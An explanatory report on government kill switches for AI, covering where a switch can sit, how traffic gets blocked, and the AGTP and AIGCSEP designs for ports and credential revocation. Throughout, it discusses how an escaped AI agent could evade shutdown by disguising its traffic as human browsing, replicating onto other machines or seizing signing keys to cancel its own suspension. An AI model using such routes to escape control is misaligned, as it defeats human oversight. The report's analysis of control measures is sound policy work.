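# Network-Level Kill Switches for AI as a Tool of Government Regulation

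## What a network-level kill switch is and how traffic gets blocked

A kill switch is a mechanism for quickly stopping or restricting a system that someone believes is causing harm. Refineries and chemical plants already rely on safety systems of this kind, which halt the process when conditions become hazardous. In 2026, American policymakers proposed kill switches for artificial intelligence, including in a bill before Congress. Some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown themselves.

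A network-level kill switch acts on the traffic to or from an AI system, not on the model or the machines running it. In a crude version, an internet provider drops every connection to a chatbot's website. More ambitious designs would give AI traffic its own protocol (an agreed set of rules by which computers exchange data) or its own credentials, so that an authority could recognise it anywhere on the network and watch, restrict or cut it off as a class. The approach is appealing because the network looks like a control point, a place that an activity must pass through and where whoever controls it can stop the activity. Whether the internet offers such a point for AI, and whether a government would use it even-handedly, depends a good deal on how networks carry and block traffic.

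### Where a switch can sit

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. The paper distinguishes several "intervention levels", from the hardware an AI system runs on to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has an owner, the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, which need not be the company that built the AI. Each level also allows both targeted and broad actions.

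| Level | Who can act | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disable all chips of a type |
| Data centre | Data-centre operator; from outside, the electricity utility | Disconnect one customer's machines | Shut down the whole site |
| Model provider | The company running the model | Close one account | Stop the model for everyone |
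| Network | Internet providers and the carriers that link them | Block one address for a while | Cut the links between many addresses |
| Software around the model | The firm that built or deployed the tools | Block one tool | Block a widely used agent program everywhere |

The damage depends on how broad the action is, not only on the level at which it is taken. Blocking one address or disconnecting one chip is a mild measure, but a broad action at either level could disable hospitals' or banks' systems along with the target.

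Some of these switches have only been proposed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that governments might place on data centres. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described one version to the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. That design would transfer control of the switch from the data-centre operator to whoever sends the message.

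The right level to act at depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering the customer's addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the software that drives it or disconnecting chips. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and online services) is harder to stop if it has escaped a contained environment without its operator noticing. The researchers expect that stopping it would require several broader switches at once and more coordination among the people who control them.

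*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University (2026), arranges the options on a ladder of six rungs, two of which are network disconnection. Voluntary disconnection, by the developer or its cloud provider, is the second rung, just above monitoring. Compelled disconnection is the fifth, just below cutting the electricity. The physical act may be much the same, but compulsion requires reaching many private parties: the carriers that move traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the landlords of shared data centres. One missed path can defeat the order, and the paper judges the legal powers for issuing it "ill-suited, untested, or both".

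Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) reached a compatible view a decade earlier in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design. They concluded that the best way to block a service is to disable it at its own server. For AI, that means a provider-level switch, operated by the company that runs the model. A network-level switch is useful mainly when the operator is unwilling, unknown or out of legal reach. It is hard to rely on in those cases, because an operator who refuses to stop also has a strong reason to evade the block.

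### One request, from a user to a website

Suppose someone at home asks an AI agent to find the price of a train ticket. The task uses at least two connections, and different network operators carry them.

The user's browser first looks up the AI company's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical IP address. Traditionally this query is unencrypted, so the user's internet provider can read it. The browser then connects to that address on port 443. A port is a number that identifies which service on the receiving computer a connection is meant for, and 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic. The browser's opening message normally includes the site's name in plain text, because one machine may host many sites and needs to know which one to use. Encryption covers the conversation only after this message, so the internet provider cannot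 see the question about trains, the answer or which page of the site the user is on.

If the agent runs in the AI company's cloud, it next opens a second connection from there to the rail company's website, going through the same steps. The user's internet provider cannot see this connection. A carrier between the cloud and the rail company can see an address in a data centre contacting a ticket site on port 443, but has nothing to link that connection to the user.

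According to Barnes and colleagues, an operator in the middle that doesn't break the encryption can see only addresses, protocol identifiers, port numbers, and the size and timing of packets, the small units into which computers divide data. The operator may also see only half of an exchange, since replies often take a different route from requests.

The site name is the most useful of these clues, but it is beginning to be hidden. In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to conceal it. The browser encrypts the greeting that names the site, using a key the hosting company has published, and wraps it in an outer greeting that reveals nothing sensitive. An observer learns which hosting company the user is contacting but not which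 of its sites. Rescorla and colleagues caution that the method is not enough by itself, because unencrypted DNS queries or a distinctive server address can still reveal the site. However, browsers can also encrypt DNS queries, and many sites share an address.

An authority that wants to see the site's name again has two unattractive options. It can require a checkpoint that impersonates each website, decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Some companies do this on their own staff's computers, but anyone who breaks into such a checkpoint can read everything passing through, including bank logins. The authority can instead block all connections that hide the name. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, a review by Hall, Aaron and colleagues for the IETF's research counterpart, reports that China did this in 2020 to connections using an earlier version of the name-hiding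 technique. The block also stopped innocuous connections.

### Four handles: port, address, name and credential

To block traffic selectively, an operator needs some mark by which to pick it out.

The simplest way to identify traffic to block is by its port. Internet providers have long blocked port 25, which carries email between servers, on home connections to reduce spam, though this also prevents customers from running their own mail servers. Hall and colleagues treat this as an exception and judge port blocking "generally not useful", because many kinds of content share a port and an application can switch to another.

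Barnes and colleagues write that widespread port blocking drove services onto ports 80 and 443, which carry ordinary web traffic and which hardly any operator can realistically close. Operators then inspected the content on port 80, services responded by encrypting it, and operators began trying to identify the encrypted channels. Giving AI agents a dedicated port, as in the proposed Agent Transfer Protocol, would be an attempt to reverse that migration. An operator can also block everything except approved traffic. Iran did this in 2020, allowing three protocols on specific ports and cutting off any connection it could not identify.

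Blocking by address is much harder to get around, because it stops every protocol at once and users have to route their traffic through some other destination. But it can also block unrelated sites that share an address. In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 addresses in order to stop 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, and thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable in Austria for two days. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) reports that about 255 million site names led to only about 16 million addresses. Fewer than ten addresses were enough to reach a fifth of the names, and a hundred reached almost half. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in governments not blocking its addresses, but the Austrian outage also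 shows that blocking a few addresses can cut off many unrelated sites.

Over-blocking (cutting off lawful services or users along with the target) reached a far larger scale in Russia. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit, reviewed the country's address blocks in 2017 and counted about 6.5 million blocked internet resources, 97 per cent of which were not the intended targets. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the owner of one such site, which had been blocked only because it shared an address with a banned one. A determined target, meanwhile, can quickly evade an address block by moving to a new address and updating one DNS record.

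Blocking by site name is more precise than blocking by IP address. An internet provider can set its DNS servers to reply that a site doesn't exist, or it can look for the name in the first message of a connection and drop the connection. Both methods leave other sites at the same address reachable, provided that the operator writes the rule correctly. DNS blocking is easy to evade. When Turkey used it against Twitter in March 2014, users switched to foreign DNS services, and Twitter grew more popular in the country until internet providers blocked its addresses. The providers eventually hijacked traffic to the foreign DNS services too. Dropping connections by name requires more expensive equipment and fails once the browser encrypts the name.

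Unlike the other three, a credential is something the AI system presents about itself. The browser that ChatGPT runs in the cloud attaches a digital signature to every web request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that a website can check this signature against keys that OpenAI publishes. The programmer Simon Willison, who examined these signatures in August 2025, called them "a rock-solid way to identify traffic from ChatGPT agent". Cloudflare checks such signatures for the sites it serves, acting as a gateway, a checkpoint that inspects requests and lets them through or refuses them. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a scheme in which the company whose infrastructure the agent runs on signs the requests.

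Credential revocation means cancelling the digital proof of identity that a system must show to get service. If websites or gateways required a valid signature, revoking an agent's credential would shut it out of all of them. The signature travels inside the encrypted request, so the website and any gateway it has hired can read it, but an ordinary internet provider along the way cannot. A regulator who wanted to use revocation would therefore need the cooperation of websites and gateway companies, but would need little from internet providers.

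### Why AI traffic is hard to pick out

An internet provider can block a well-known chatbot by its domain name, as long as that name is visible. AI traffic in general has no such identifier. It runs over port 443 with the same encryption as banking and shopping. ChatGPT's agent visits sites with a real browser, and Arcjet, a web-security vendor, notes that its visits would look like those of an ordinary Chrome user if it did not sign its requests.

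IP addresses do not separate AI traffic from other traffic either. Cloudflare assigns its customers addresses from a shared pool and offers no dedicated ones on its Free, Pro and Business plans, so a small AI service on one of those plans shares addresses with unrelated sites such as shops and newspapers. At the other end of the agent's connection, blocking a cloud company's addresses would also block whatever else that company hosts there. The remaining option is to guess what the traffic is from the size and timing of its packets. Hall and colleagues describe this kind of statistical identification as expensive and often imprecise, although censors do use it against tools for evading their blocks.

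Dedicated ports, protocols and credentials would give AI traffic the identifying mark it lacks, but the AI system or its operator has to apply that mark. A company that complies becomes easy to block, but an agent that has escaped its operator can disguise its traffic as ordinary web browsing. It can do this because, as Barnes and colleagues write, on the internet "nearly any authorized avenue of communication can be used as a transport" for other traffic, including forbidden traffic.

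Refusing all unmarked traffic could work well for a service that only AI agents use. On the open web, people's traffic is also unmarked, so websites would have to either demand proof of identity from people too or keep admitting agents that pass for people.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

Advocates of a technical switch may call it neutral, and the word can mean two quite different things here.

Network neutrality grew out of the end-to-end principle, an early internet design idea. In its simple form, the principle holds that the network should only deliver packets and leave everything else to the computers at either end. *An Architecture For Edge Networking Services* (Brown, Marx and colleagues, 2024) explains that the principle kept the technical side of applications out of the network, while network neutrality kept out the economic side by requiring carriers not to discriminate unfairly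 between packets based on what they carry. The paper quotes Tim Wu, a legal scholar who helped originate the idea of network neutrality, calling the end-to-end principle its "close cousin, if not the direct ancestor".

A network-level kill switch is neutral as a regulatory tool if it is applied the same way in similar cases, no matter who controls it or whom it is used against. Two AI services that pose the same danger should be treated the same, even if one belongs to a friend of the government and the other to a foreign rival.

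A switch for AI traffic breaks network neutrality by design, because it lets carriers identify one kind of traffic and handle it differently. It may still be lawful, since legal definitions of "unfairly" vary, and it isn't necessarily unfair. The port 25 rule discriminates against a kind of traffic, but an internet provider that applies it to all its home customers treats them alike. Conversely, a credential switch run by companies such as Cloudflare, which sit between websites and their visitors, could favour one AI company over another even if carriers stayed neutral. Brown and colleagues observe that no equivalent of the network neutrality rules binds these companies, which may charge some customers more or turn them away.

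Making AI traffic recognisable can also lead to unfair treatment. A mark that lets a regulator stop a dangerous agent also lets an internet provider slow down a competitor's assistant, or a government find out who is using a banned one. The mark works the same way in each case, so laws and oversight would be needed to separate acceptable uses from abuses. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticise lawmakers for leaving unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

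### Five tests for a switch

Blocks on chatbots, pirate football streams and whole national networks have little in common technically, but the same five tests apply to all: reach, precision, speed, neutrality and reversibility. Reach and precision roughly match criteria that Barnes and colleagues proposed for any blocking system.

Reach is how much of the targeted activity the switch stops once the target and its users have had a chance to respond. It depends on jurisdiction as well as engineering, because a government's order binds only the networks within its power. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Peter Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a worldwide one would be close to impossible.

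A kill switch is precise if it blocks little besides its target. The Austrian order was imprecise, and so was Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube within the country in 2008. Its national telecom company announced false routes to YouTube's addresses, which leaked abroad and took the site down around the world.

Speed is the time from recognising a danger to stopping it, and sending the command usually takes up little of that time. Feldgoise and colleagues note that officials first have to work out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them. All of this has to happen faster than the AI system can act. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A network block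 has the same problem.

Neutrality here means what it means for a regulator, which is treating like cases alike. Judging whether a kill switch is neutral requires looking beyond the rule to whom the holder has used the switch against and who could have stopped a misuse. An even-handed rule can still fall mainly on one company or one group of users.

Reversibility is how quickly and completely the holder can undo the block, whether after a mistake or once the danger has passed. YouTube came back about two hours after the Pakistani leak because network operators around the world reconfigured their equipment to ignore the false routes. Operators don't mobilize like that to lift an ordinary block. Barnes and colleagues found that it can be hard to know when to unblock. If an operator cuts off a computer because an attacker has taken it over, there may be no outside sign that its owner has since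 repaired it. The owner of a site blocked by mistake may not know about the block. Cloudflare learned of the Austrian order from complaints to its support desk and then from press reports.

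## A separate port for AI agents: the Agent Transfer Protocol

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) would give AI agents their own protocol and port, 4480. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic designed it and published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that carries no endorsement. In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, Hood (2026) proposes moving agents to AGTP while keeping people's traffic on HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use.

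Hood presents AGTP as transport and governance infrastructure, not as a kill switch. The idea that a government could stop AI agents by closing port 4480 is an inference from the design, and it needs testing.

### Why agents would leave HTTP

Hood complains that network operators cannot tell an agent's request from a person's, because both arrive over HTTP in the same form. To measure traffic from agents, an operator has to add monitoring to each application, which is expensive and easy to evade. HTTP also has few verbs, so an agent that summarises a document, makes a reservation and plans a trip sends three requests all labelled POST, and the purpose of each appears only in its contents. Nothing in HTTP itself identifies the agent, the person responsible for it or what it has permission to do.

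Hood argues against extending HTTP instead, because a new verb would need the agreement of the whole IETF and existing software would have to handle it. New identity fields could interact unpredictably with the caches and relays that companies built for human traffic. Hood also argues that extra fields would not separate agent traffic from human traffic, because network equipment sorts HTTP requests by verbs and fields that people and agents share.

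This last argument is only partly right. ChatGPT's request signatures are extra fields that websites and gateways can use to recognise the agent. Encryption hides these fields from carriers, but AGTP is encrypted too. Hood requires TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption, on every connection. A carrier would see the port number but not the agent's identity, its permissions or the verb, so it would learn from AGTP only that a connection to port 4480 probably comes from an agent.

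A separate port would let an operator count agent connections, slow them down or drop them all with a single firewall rule, without decrypting anything. Websites would stay on port 443, so the rule would not take down unrelated sites as Austria's address block did. People could also keep talking to chatbots, since those conversations are human traffic.

But everyone else on the network path can also see the port, so AGTP carries the surveillance and favouritism risks of any visible mark. Firewalls that allow only ordinary web ports would also block it.

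### Identity and permissions

An AGTP agent gets its identity from a registrar, which Hood also calls a governance platform. The registrar issues a signed founding document, the "Agent Genesis", which records who owns the agent and what the agent may do. A mathematical function turns the document into a 256-bit number, the Agent-ID. Changing any part of the document would produce a different number, so anyone who repeats the calculation can detect tampering.

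The agent puts its Agent-ID on each request and may add an Authority-Scope field listing the permissions it is claiming for that request. These cannot go beyond the permissions in its identity document. *AGTP*, Hood's article for developers, gives the example of a travel agent that may make bookings and spend up to $2,500.

How much an Agent-ID proves depends on how carefully the server checks it. At the lowest of Hood's three levels, the server only logs whatever ID the agent sent. At the middle level, it fetches the identity document for that ID and verifies the registrar's signature. None of the steps Hood lists for this check requires the sender to prove that the ID is its own, so a rogue agent could apparently copy a reputable agent's ID and pass. An optional extension prevents this by giving each agent a certificate with a private key, which the agent must use when it opens a connection.

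The same extension allows for "Scope-Enforcement Points", gateways and similar equipment that refuse requests outside an agent's permissions before they reach the application. If the travel agent asked for someone's medical records, the gateway would reject the request. But it would let through a fraudulent booking for $2,000, because it checks the kind of action and not its purpose. An agent that hands part of its task to another agent can pass on only narrower permissions than its own.

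As with ChatGPT's signatures, only the service or a gateway company it has hired can make these checks, because TLS 1.3 hides the agent's certificate from carriers.

### Suspending and revoking an agent

Suppose the travel agent starts making bookings that nobody asked for. AGTP has four commands that sound relevant.

| Command | Effect | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| SUSPEND | Pauses one session | Yes, the agent resumes with a one-time code |
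| DEACTIVATE | Suspends the agent's registration | Yes, with REINSTATE |
| REINSTATE | Makes a suspended agent active again | Yes, with DEACTIVATE |
| REVOKE | Retires the Agent-ID for good | No, the agent needs a new registration and a new ID |

SUSPEND pauses an agent's session during ordinary work. Hood's reasons for using it include waiting for input and taking a scheduled pause, and the agent itself receives the code for resuming. SUSPEND does not affect the agent's registration or its other sessions.

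To take the travel agent out of service, its registrar would send DEACTIVATE to the server that holds the agent's record, giving a reason such as a fraud review. The server would change the agent's status from active to suspended, sign an entry in the agent's log and stop accepting requests addressed to it. Every AGTP server and gateway must also reject requests from any agent whose Agent-ID does not lead to an active record in a registry that the server or gateway can reach. If the review cleared the agent, the registrar would send REINSTATE, and the agent would return with the same ID.

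REVOKE follows the same path but is permanent. Servers should notify subscribing registries within 60 seconds, and until the notice arrives, a revoked agent's certificate may still work. Hood therefore tells services that need strict enforcement to check an agent's log before trusting the agent. DEACTIVATE, REINSTATE and REVOKE are new to the core of the protocol. The May 2026 version listed twelve core methods, including SUSPEND but not these three.

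These commands are precise because they act on one agent, and DEACTIVATE is easy to reverse. Their weakness is their limited reach. They don't stop the agent's program, which keeps running. Servers that follow AGTP stop cooperating with the agent, but it can still use HTTP.

The protocol also gives regulators no command of their own for stopping an agent. In production systems, only the registrar that issued an agent's founding document may change that agent's status, and servers enforce this by checking the registrar's key. A looser mode lets anyone suspend any agent, but Hood forbids it in production. Hood describes one set-up as "regulator-friendly" because anyone can read an agent's history, although only the registrar can change the agent's status. A government that wanted to stop an agent would have to order the registrar to do it, and the registrar might be abroad.

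The control point for AGTP's own stopping tools is therefore the registry, not the port. Servers must reject any agent whose record they cannot reach, so a registry outage could shut out every agent registered there, whether it was caused by a government order, an attack or a fault.

### Governance zones

In *Maybe the G in AGTP Stands for Governance*, Hood describes a way to separate jurisdictions by registering agents in zones, such as one for European data-protection law or American healthcare. Each request would carry a zone label, and enforcement points would block requests between zones that the rules forbid. A regulator might find this more useful than a port block, because it could cut agents off from services across a legal border without affecting domestic traffic.

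The June draft does not yet include this. Hood reserves the zone label for a future revision, and until then servers must not require it and may ignore it. Each agent's founding document has a mandatory "governance zone" field, but the values given are development, staging and production, which are stages of building software, not legal territories. Services can enforce zones by their own methods, but without a common label a regulator could not rely on them all to recognise the same borders.

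### One author and few users

Hood published the first version in March 2026 as *Agent Transfer Protocol (ATP)* and had reached version 09 by 28 June. That version expires on 30 December 2026. The draft is an independent submission, outside the IETF's working groups, and its intended status is "informational", so it is not on the way to becoming an internet standard. Hood's article for developers describes AGTP more favourably, as "being developed as an open standard at the IETF". On 9 May 2026, the IETF's *Chris Hood* page listed nine active drafts and no RFCs, the series in which the IETF publishes finished documents.

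The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the internet's registries of numbers, assigned port 4480 to AGTP. This reserves the number so that no other service claims it, but it is not an endorsement of the protocol.

Hood also has pending patent applications that may cover the certificate extension, the Agent Genesis and ACTIVATE, the method that brings an agent into service. Hood offers a royalty-free licence and writes that the patent claims do not affect anyone who implements only the core protocol. This seems to conflict with the rest of the draft, in which every Agent-ID derives from an Agent Genesis and every implementation must support ACTIVATE. If a government made AGTP compulsory, a whole industry might have to accept Hood's licence terms.

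Hood wrote in June that no production implementations existed. The developer article describes early working software: a reference version written in Python, a live registry, and a gateway for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's rules for connecting AI models to tools. Those servers can run unchanged behind the gateway.

Hood also reports a benchmark of 7,200 trials, in which leading models picked the right operation 10 to 29 percentage points more often when its name described the agent's intention. This gain could attract developers to the protocol even if they don't care about regulation. But it comes from the names, which a service could probably adopt without moving to a new port.

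Harjot Singh, a developer of multi-agent software, commented under the article that a protocol is only as useful as the agents that support it, and that successful protocols usually wrap something people already use. Hood agreed that "Cold-start is the real problem" and pointed to the gateway as the solution. Network engineers seem to have published little about AGTP. A separate IETF group on agent protocols was still rewriting its charter when Forkast, a news outlet, reported on its discussions. In those discussions, Stephen Farrell had raised the complexity of authorisation, and George Fletcher had raised the difficulty of defining trust boundaries among many agents. Both concerns also apply to AGTP, because its permissions have to hold across organisations that may not trust one another.

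### What closing the port would stop

If AGTP were widely used, and port 4480 carried 60 per cent of legitimate agent traffic but only 5 per cent of harmful agent traffic, closing the port would block most of the legitimate traffic and leave 95 per cent of the harmful traffic unaffected. These figures are invented, but the port is likely to carry a larger share of legitimate traffic than of harmful traffic, because people who intend harm have good reason to avoid a port that marks and logs their agents.

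Suppose agents make a million legitimate requests and a thousand harmful ones an hour. Closing the port would stop 600,000 of the legitimate requests and 50 of the harmful ones. If an operator could somehow identify all agent traffic and dropped 5 per cent of it at random, that would also stop about 50 harmful requests, but only 50,000 legitimate ones. Closing the port stops twelve times as many legitimate requests because honest operators are more likely to use it.

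Wider adoption alone would not help. If 90 per cent of legitimate traffic moved to the port but the share of harmful traffic using it stayed at 5 per cent, closing the port would disrupt more legitimate traffic without stopping any more harm.

Even the 5 per cent may not stay blocked. Hood allows servers to run AGTP on other ports, with the port number written into the agent's address. Hood also provides for gateways that accept HTTP requests and pass them to AGTP services, so an agent could reach the same service through port 443. Developers of legitimate agents would probably build in such a fallback, if only to cope with restrictive firewalls. Blocking AGTP's own port would then do less harm, but it would hardly work as a kill switch.

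Accidents are a stronger argument for the port. If a faulty update made a popular, properly registered agent misbehave, most of the harmful traffic might well use port 4480. Closing the port would block that traffic, but it would also block every other agent's traffic on the port. DEACTIVATE or a provider-level switch would stop only the faulty agent. Blocking the port would be worth the disruption mainly when many registered agents failed at once and nobody could work out which ones to suspend.

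A separate port is also more useful to someone who controls the machines. A company could run its agents on computers whose firewall allows outgoing traffic only on port 4480. An agent there couldn't switch to HTTP without breaking through the firewall, so closing the port would cut it off. A regulator could require data centres to set up their machines this way, but it would rely on the operators to comply, and the rule wouldn't affect an agent that had already moved elsewhere.

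The port block also does badly on neutrality. It treats everyone on port 4480 alike but exempts companies that never adopted AGTP, even if their agents are just as dangerous. Companies that expected a shutdown would have a reason to stay on HTTP.

### Making the port compulsory

The best reply to these objections is that services could refuse agents that don't use the port. A harmful agent would then have to either register and risk suspension or go without service. The harmful share of traffic on the port might rise from 5 per cent to most of it, and closing the port would stop far more of the harm.

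This would require services to support AGTP. The rail company's website in the earlier example uses HTTP, so an agent that obeyed the rule could not look up a fare until the company added an AGTP server or a gateway. Services would also have to check certificates, since otherwise a harmful agent could use the right port with a copied ID.

They would then have to turn away agents that still used port 443, where a disguised agent passes for a person. A service that guessed which visitors were agents would sometimes turn away people, much as anti-piracy blocking has cut off legitimate services by misidentifying traffic.

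Nearly all services would also have to take part. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because a shop that kept admitting unmarked agents would win the sales its rivals refused. A law could enforce the agreement, but only within one country's territory, and an escaped agent might need just one foreign company willing to rent it a server. During a shutdown, services would also have to keep refusing HTTP connections from their own customers' agents, just when those customers most wanted an exception.

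The idea is more realistic where a few companies control something that agents need, such as card payments. Hood's design includes a signed statement that a user has authorised a purchase, which a payment network could verify without adopting AGTP. If the card networks required this statement for every purchase by an agent, an unregistered agent would find it harder to spend money openly. It could still pose as a human shopper, and many kinds of harm, such as breaking into computers, don't require a card.

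In each of these arrangements, the service refuses the agent because of its identity, which it could also check on port 443. Making the port compulsory would therefore require services across an entire market to check credentials. If they did, a separate port would add little beyond letting carriers see which traffic came from agents.

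## Stopping agents by revoking their credentials: the Covenant draft and related designs

If services have to check every agent's credentials anyway, agents don't need a separate port. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) leaves them on HTTP and has each agent attach a signed badge to its requests. Services check the badge against a public registry and refuse the request if an authority has revoked the badge.

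J.P. Howlett, an independent author in the United States, submitted the design to the IETF as an Internet-Draft on 8 June 2026. Its formal name is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Control and Service Exchange Protocol, or AIGCSEP. This version expires on 10 December. The first page gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's listing shows none. Howlett names no company that uses the design.

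Howlett's main interest is commerce. Agents would find and buy services within limits set by their owners. An agent that broke the rules would lose access to that market.

### Planes, badges and a chain of authority

AIGCSEP divides an agent's communications into three planes. The data plane carries the work, such as questions, answers and files. The service control plane carries diagnostics and usage limits, which the agent and its developers can see. The governance control plane holds the signing keys, the passwords and the stop commands, and no AI process may act in it. Howlett requires the governance equipment to run separately from anything the agent can reach, because an agent that got the keys could forge a badge or cancel its own suspension.

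The agent doesn't hold its owner's passwords either. It asks a protected store, the Vault, to make requests for it and add the password without revealing it. For purchases, the Vault gives the agent a spending token that works like a prepaid card. The token in Howlett's example has a $10 limit, covers only computing and data, and expires the same day.

Authority passes down a tree, which in Howlett's example runs from the federal government to New Jersey, a company, a user and finally the user's agent. Each level can add restrictions for those below it but cannot relax any it has inherited. The top authority's key signs the keys of agencies and companies, and the company's key signs the agent's badge. The badge names the agent, its owner and the company, and in Howlett's example it is valid for about six hours.

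Every participating gateway must check the badge on each incoming connection and refuse any agent whose badge is revoked or missing. People's browsers don't have badges, so an online shop would need a separate entrance for people, and Howlett offers no way to stop agents from posing as people to use it.

The badge also reduces privacy. Its contents are encoded but not encrypted within the request, so every service an agent visits can read who owns the agent.

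### Three levels of stop

| Level | Effect | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Suspend | The agent pauses but keeps its place in the task | The same or a higher authority must approve |
| 1, Terminate | The session ends and unsettled payments lapse | The operator may restart the agent |
| 2, Halt | Everything within the order's scope stops at once, and no new agents can start there | The same or a higher authority must sign a resume order |

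Anyone with authority over part of the tree may use any of these levels, but only on the part below their own position. A family could suspend the children's AI, a company could halt all its own agents, and a regulator could halt every agent registered in its territory. Howlett stresses that the protocol "defines no global kill-switch".

The rule protects companies from rivals and foreign governments, but it depends on where an agent is registered rather than where it does damage. A German regulator could not use these commands on an American-registered agent that was attacking German hospitals. But an American revocation would shut the agent out of participating services in Germany too, because every participating gateway uses the same registry.

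One of Howlett's examples seems to break the rule. In it, the Federal Trade Commission halts an entire company because of a "pending regulatory investigation", but the sample tree places the company below New Jersey and the federal government, not below the commission. The order might still be valid, because Howlett allows several trees to exist at once, but then somebody has to decide which tree takes priority.

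Support for Halt also appears to be optional. The list of mandatory features includes Suspend and Terminate but not Halt, the level a regulator would probably want in an emergency.

### From the order to its effect

Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example is making bookings that nobody asked for. Monitoring software detects the unusual number of transactions and logs a warning. The company's governance software writes a Terminate order for that one agent, signs it with the company's key and sends it to the agent's handler, which holds the agent's "Leash Key". The handler uses this key to sign the record of everything the agent does, and the agent has no access to it.

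The handler suspends the short-lived key that the agent uses to make requests, and the Vault blocks the agent's pending purchases. Requests already under way come back marked as interrupted. The Vault cancels and refunds payments that haven't settled, but settled ones stand, so the owner might still have to seek a refund from a merchant, such as a hotel. Finally, the company records the stop in a tamper-evident ledger and notifies the owner, who can appeal under the company's own policy.

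This all relies on the handler. If the handler ignores the order, or the agent has escaped to another machine, the authority can revoke the agent's credentials instead:

1. The authority signs a notice revoking the agent's Leash Key and posts it to the public registry.
2. Gateways pick up the notice from the registry.
3. The next time the agent contacts a participating service, the gateway finds the revoked key, drops the connection and logs the refusal.
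4. The Vault freezes the agent's spending tokens and cancels its unsettled payments, without waiting for a separate stop order.
5. The agent keeps running on whatever machine it occupies, but it can no longer buy computing power or data from participating companies.

To return, the agent needs a new badge, which the company issues after a review.

Howlett describes the gateway checks as "real-time", but gateways may reuse an earlier answer for a period that the registry's operator chooses. If that period were five minutes, an agent making ten requests a second could make up to 3,000 more after its credentials were revoked. Howlett also lets busy systems approve small payments against a pre-signed allowance, which lasts an hour in the example, but doesn't explain how a revocation would end an allowance already in use.

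An authority can revoke a single agent's credentials. It can also revoke the company key used to sign those credentials, which would disable all the company's agents at once, including any that a hospital or bank relied on.

Howlett argues that revocation needs only a majority of gateways, payment companies and computing providers to adopt it, and compares a revoked agent to a bank that loses its charter and can no longer use the licensed payment network. The argument is convincing for an agent whose harm depends on spending money through that network. But like a compulsory port, revocation doesn't cover companies outside the scheme or harms that require no payment.

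### Who holds the top key

Howlett calls AIGCSEP a "values-neutral execution pipeline", meaning that it verifies identities and carries out signed orders, while lawmakers decide what to allow. This is true in a narrow sense, because parents, companies and regulators all use the same commands, and nothing in the commands' format favours one AI company over another.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the right key approved the order. If an official halted one company's agents but spared a political ally's equally dangerous ones, every gateway would accept the order. Howlett writes that the design is compatible with "any legitimate government", but people who seized the keys in a coup could also use them.

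Some design choices also favour the top authority. Only the same or a higher authority can lift a Halt, so a company halted by the top authority cannot turn to a higher one. The order must give a reason, but a few words are enough, and it doesn't need an expiry date.

Howlett leaves each country to decide who should hold the top key, but writes that it is "natural to assume" the executive would have the final say over stops under emergency powers. The draft does not settle how courts would take part. A court might have one key, or each judge might have one and a majority might have to sign. Until someone settles this, an executive could halt a company and a court would have no command of its own to lift the order. The court could rule against the government, but it would have to rely on the government to comply.

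Holders of a top key, however, must keep it offline and get several people's approval for each use. Every stop is recorded in the ledger, where oversight bodies can verify who signed it. This leaves much more evidence than a minister's private phone call to an AI company. These precautions would slow an emergency order from the top, but the delay is probably worth it for a nationwide halt, given how much damage a mistaken one could do.

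The registry's operator would also have much power, and Howlett doesn't say who would run it. The operator could shut an agent out by listing a false revocation, at least until someone checked the signature. If gateways queried the registry about each visitor, the operator could also see which agents used which services.

### Email as a precedent

Justin Flores wants checks at a similar boundary, mainly to protect children from manipulative chatbots. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, Flores argues that AI companies can't be trusted to check themselves, pointing to containment failures that one company took about three months to notice. Flores would adapt the methods email providers already use to verify senders, report on their reputations, and enforce rules about what to deliver.

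When a mail server receives a message with a bank's address as the sender, it can look up which servers the bank has authorised and check the message's digital signature. If the checks fail, the bank's published policy specifies whether the server should accept, quarantine or reject the message. The server can also send the bank a summary of the mail it has received in the bank's name. A fraudulent message can still pass these checks, because a spammer can register a domain and sign mail from it correctly, so mail providers also judge senders by their past behaviour.

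Reputation is a slow way to stop an agent. It could help a school avoid a chatbot company with a record of harmful answers, but a newly escaped agent has no record. An agent that abused a reputable company's credentials would benefit from that company's reputation until complaints came in.

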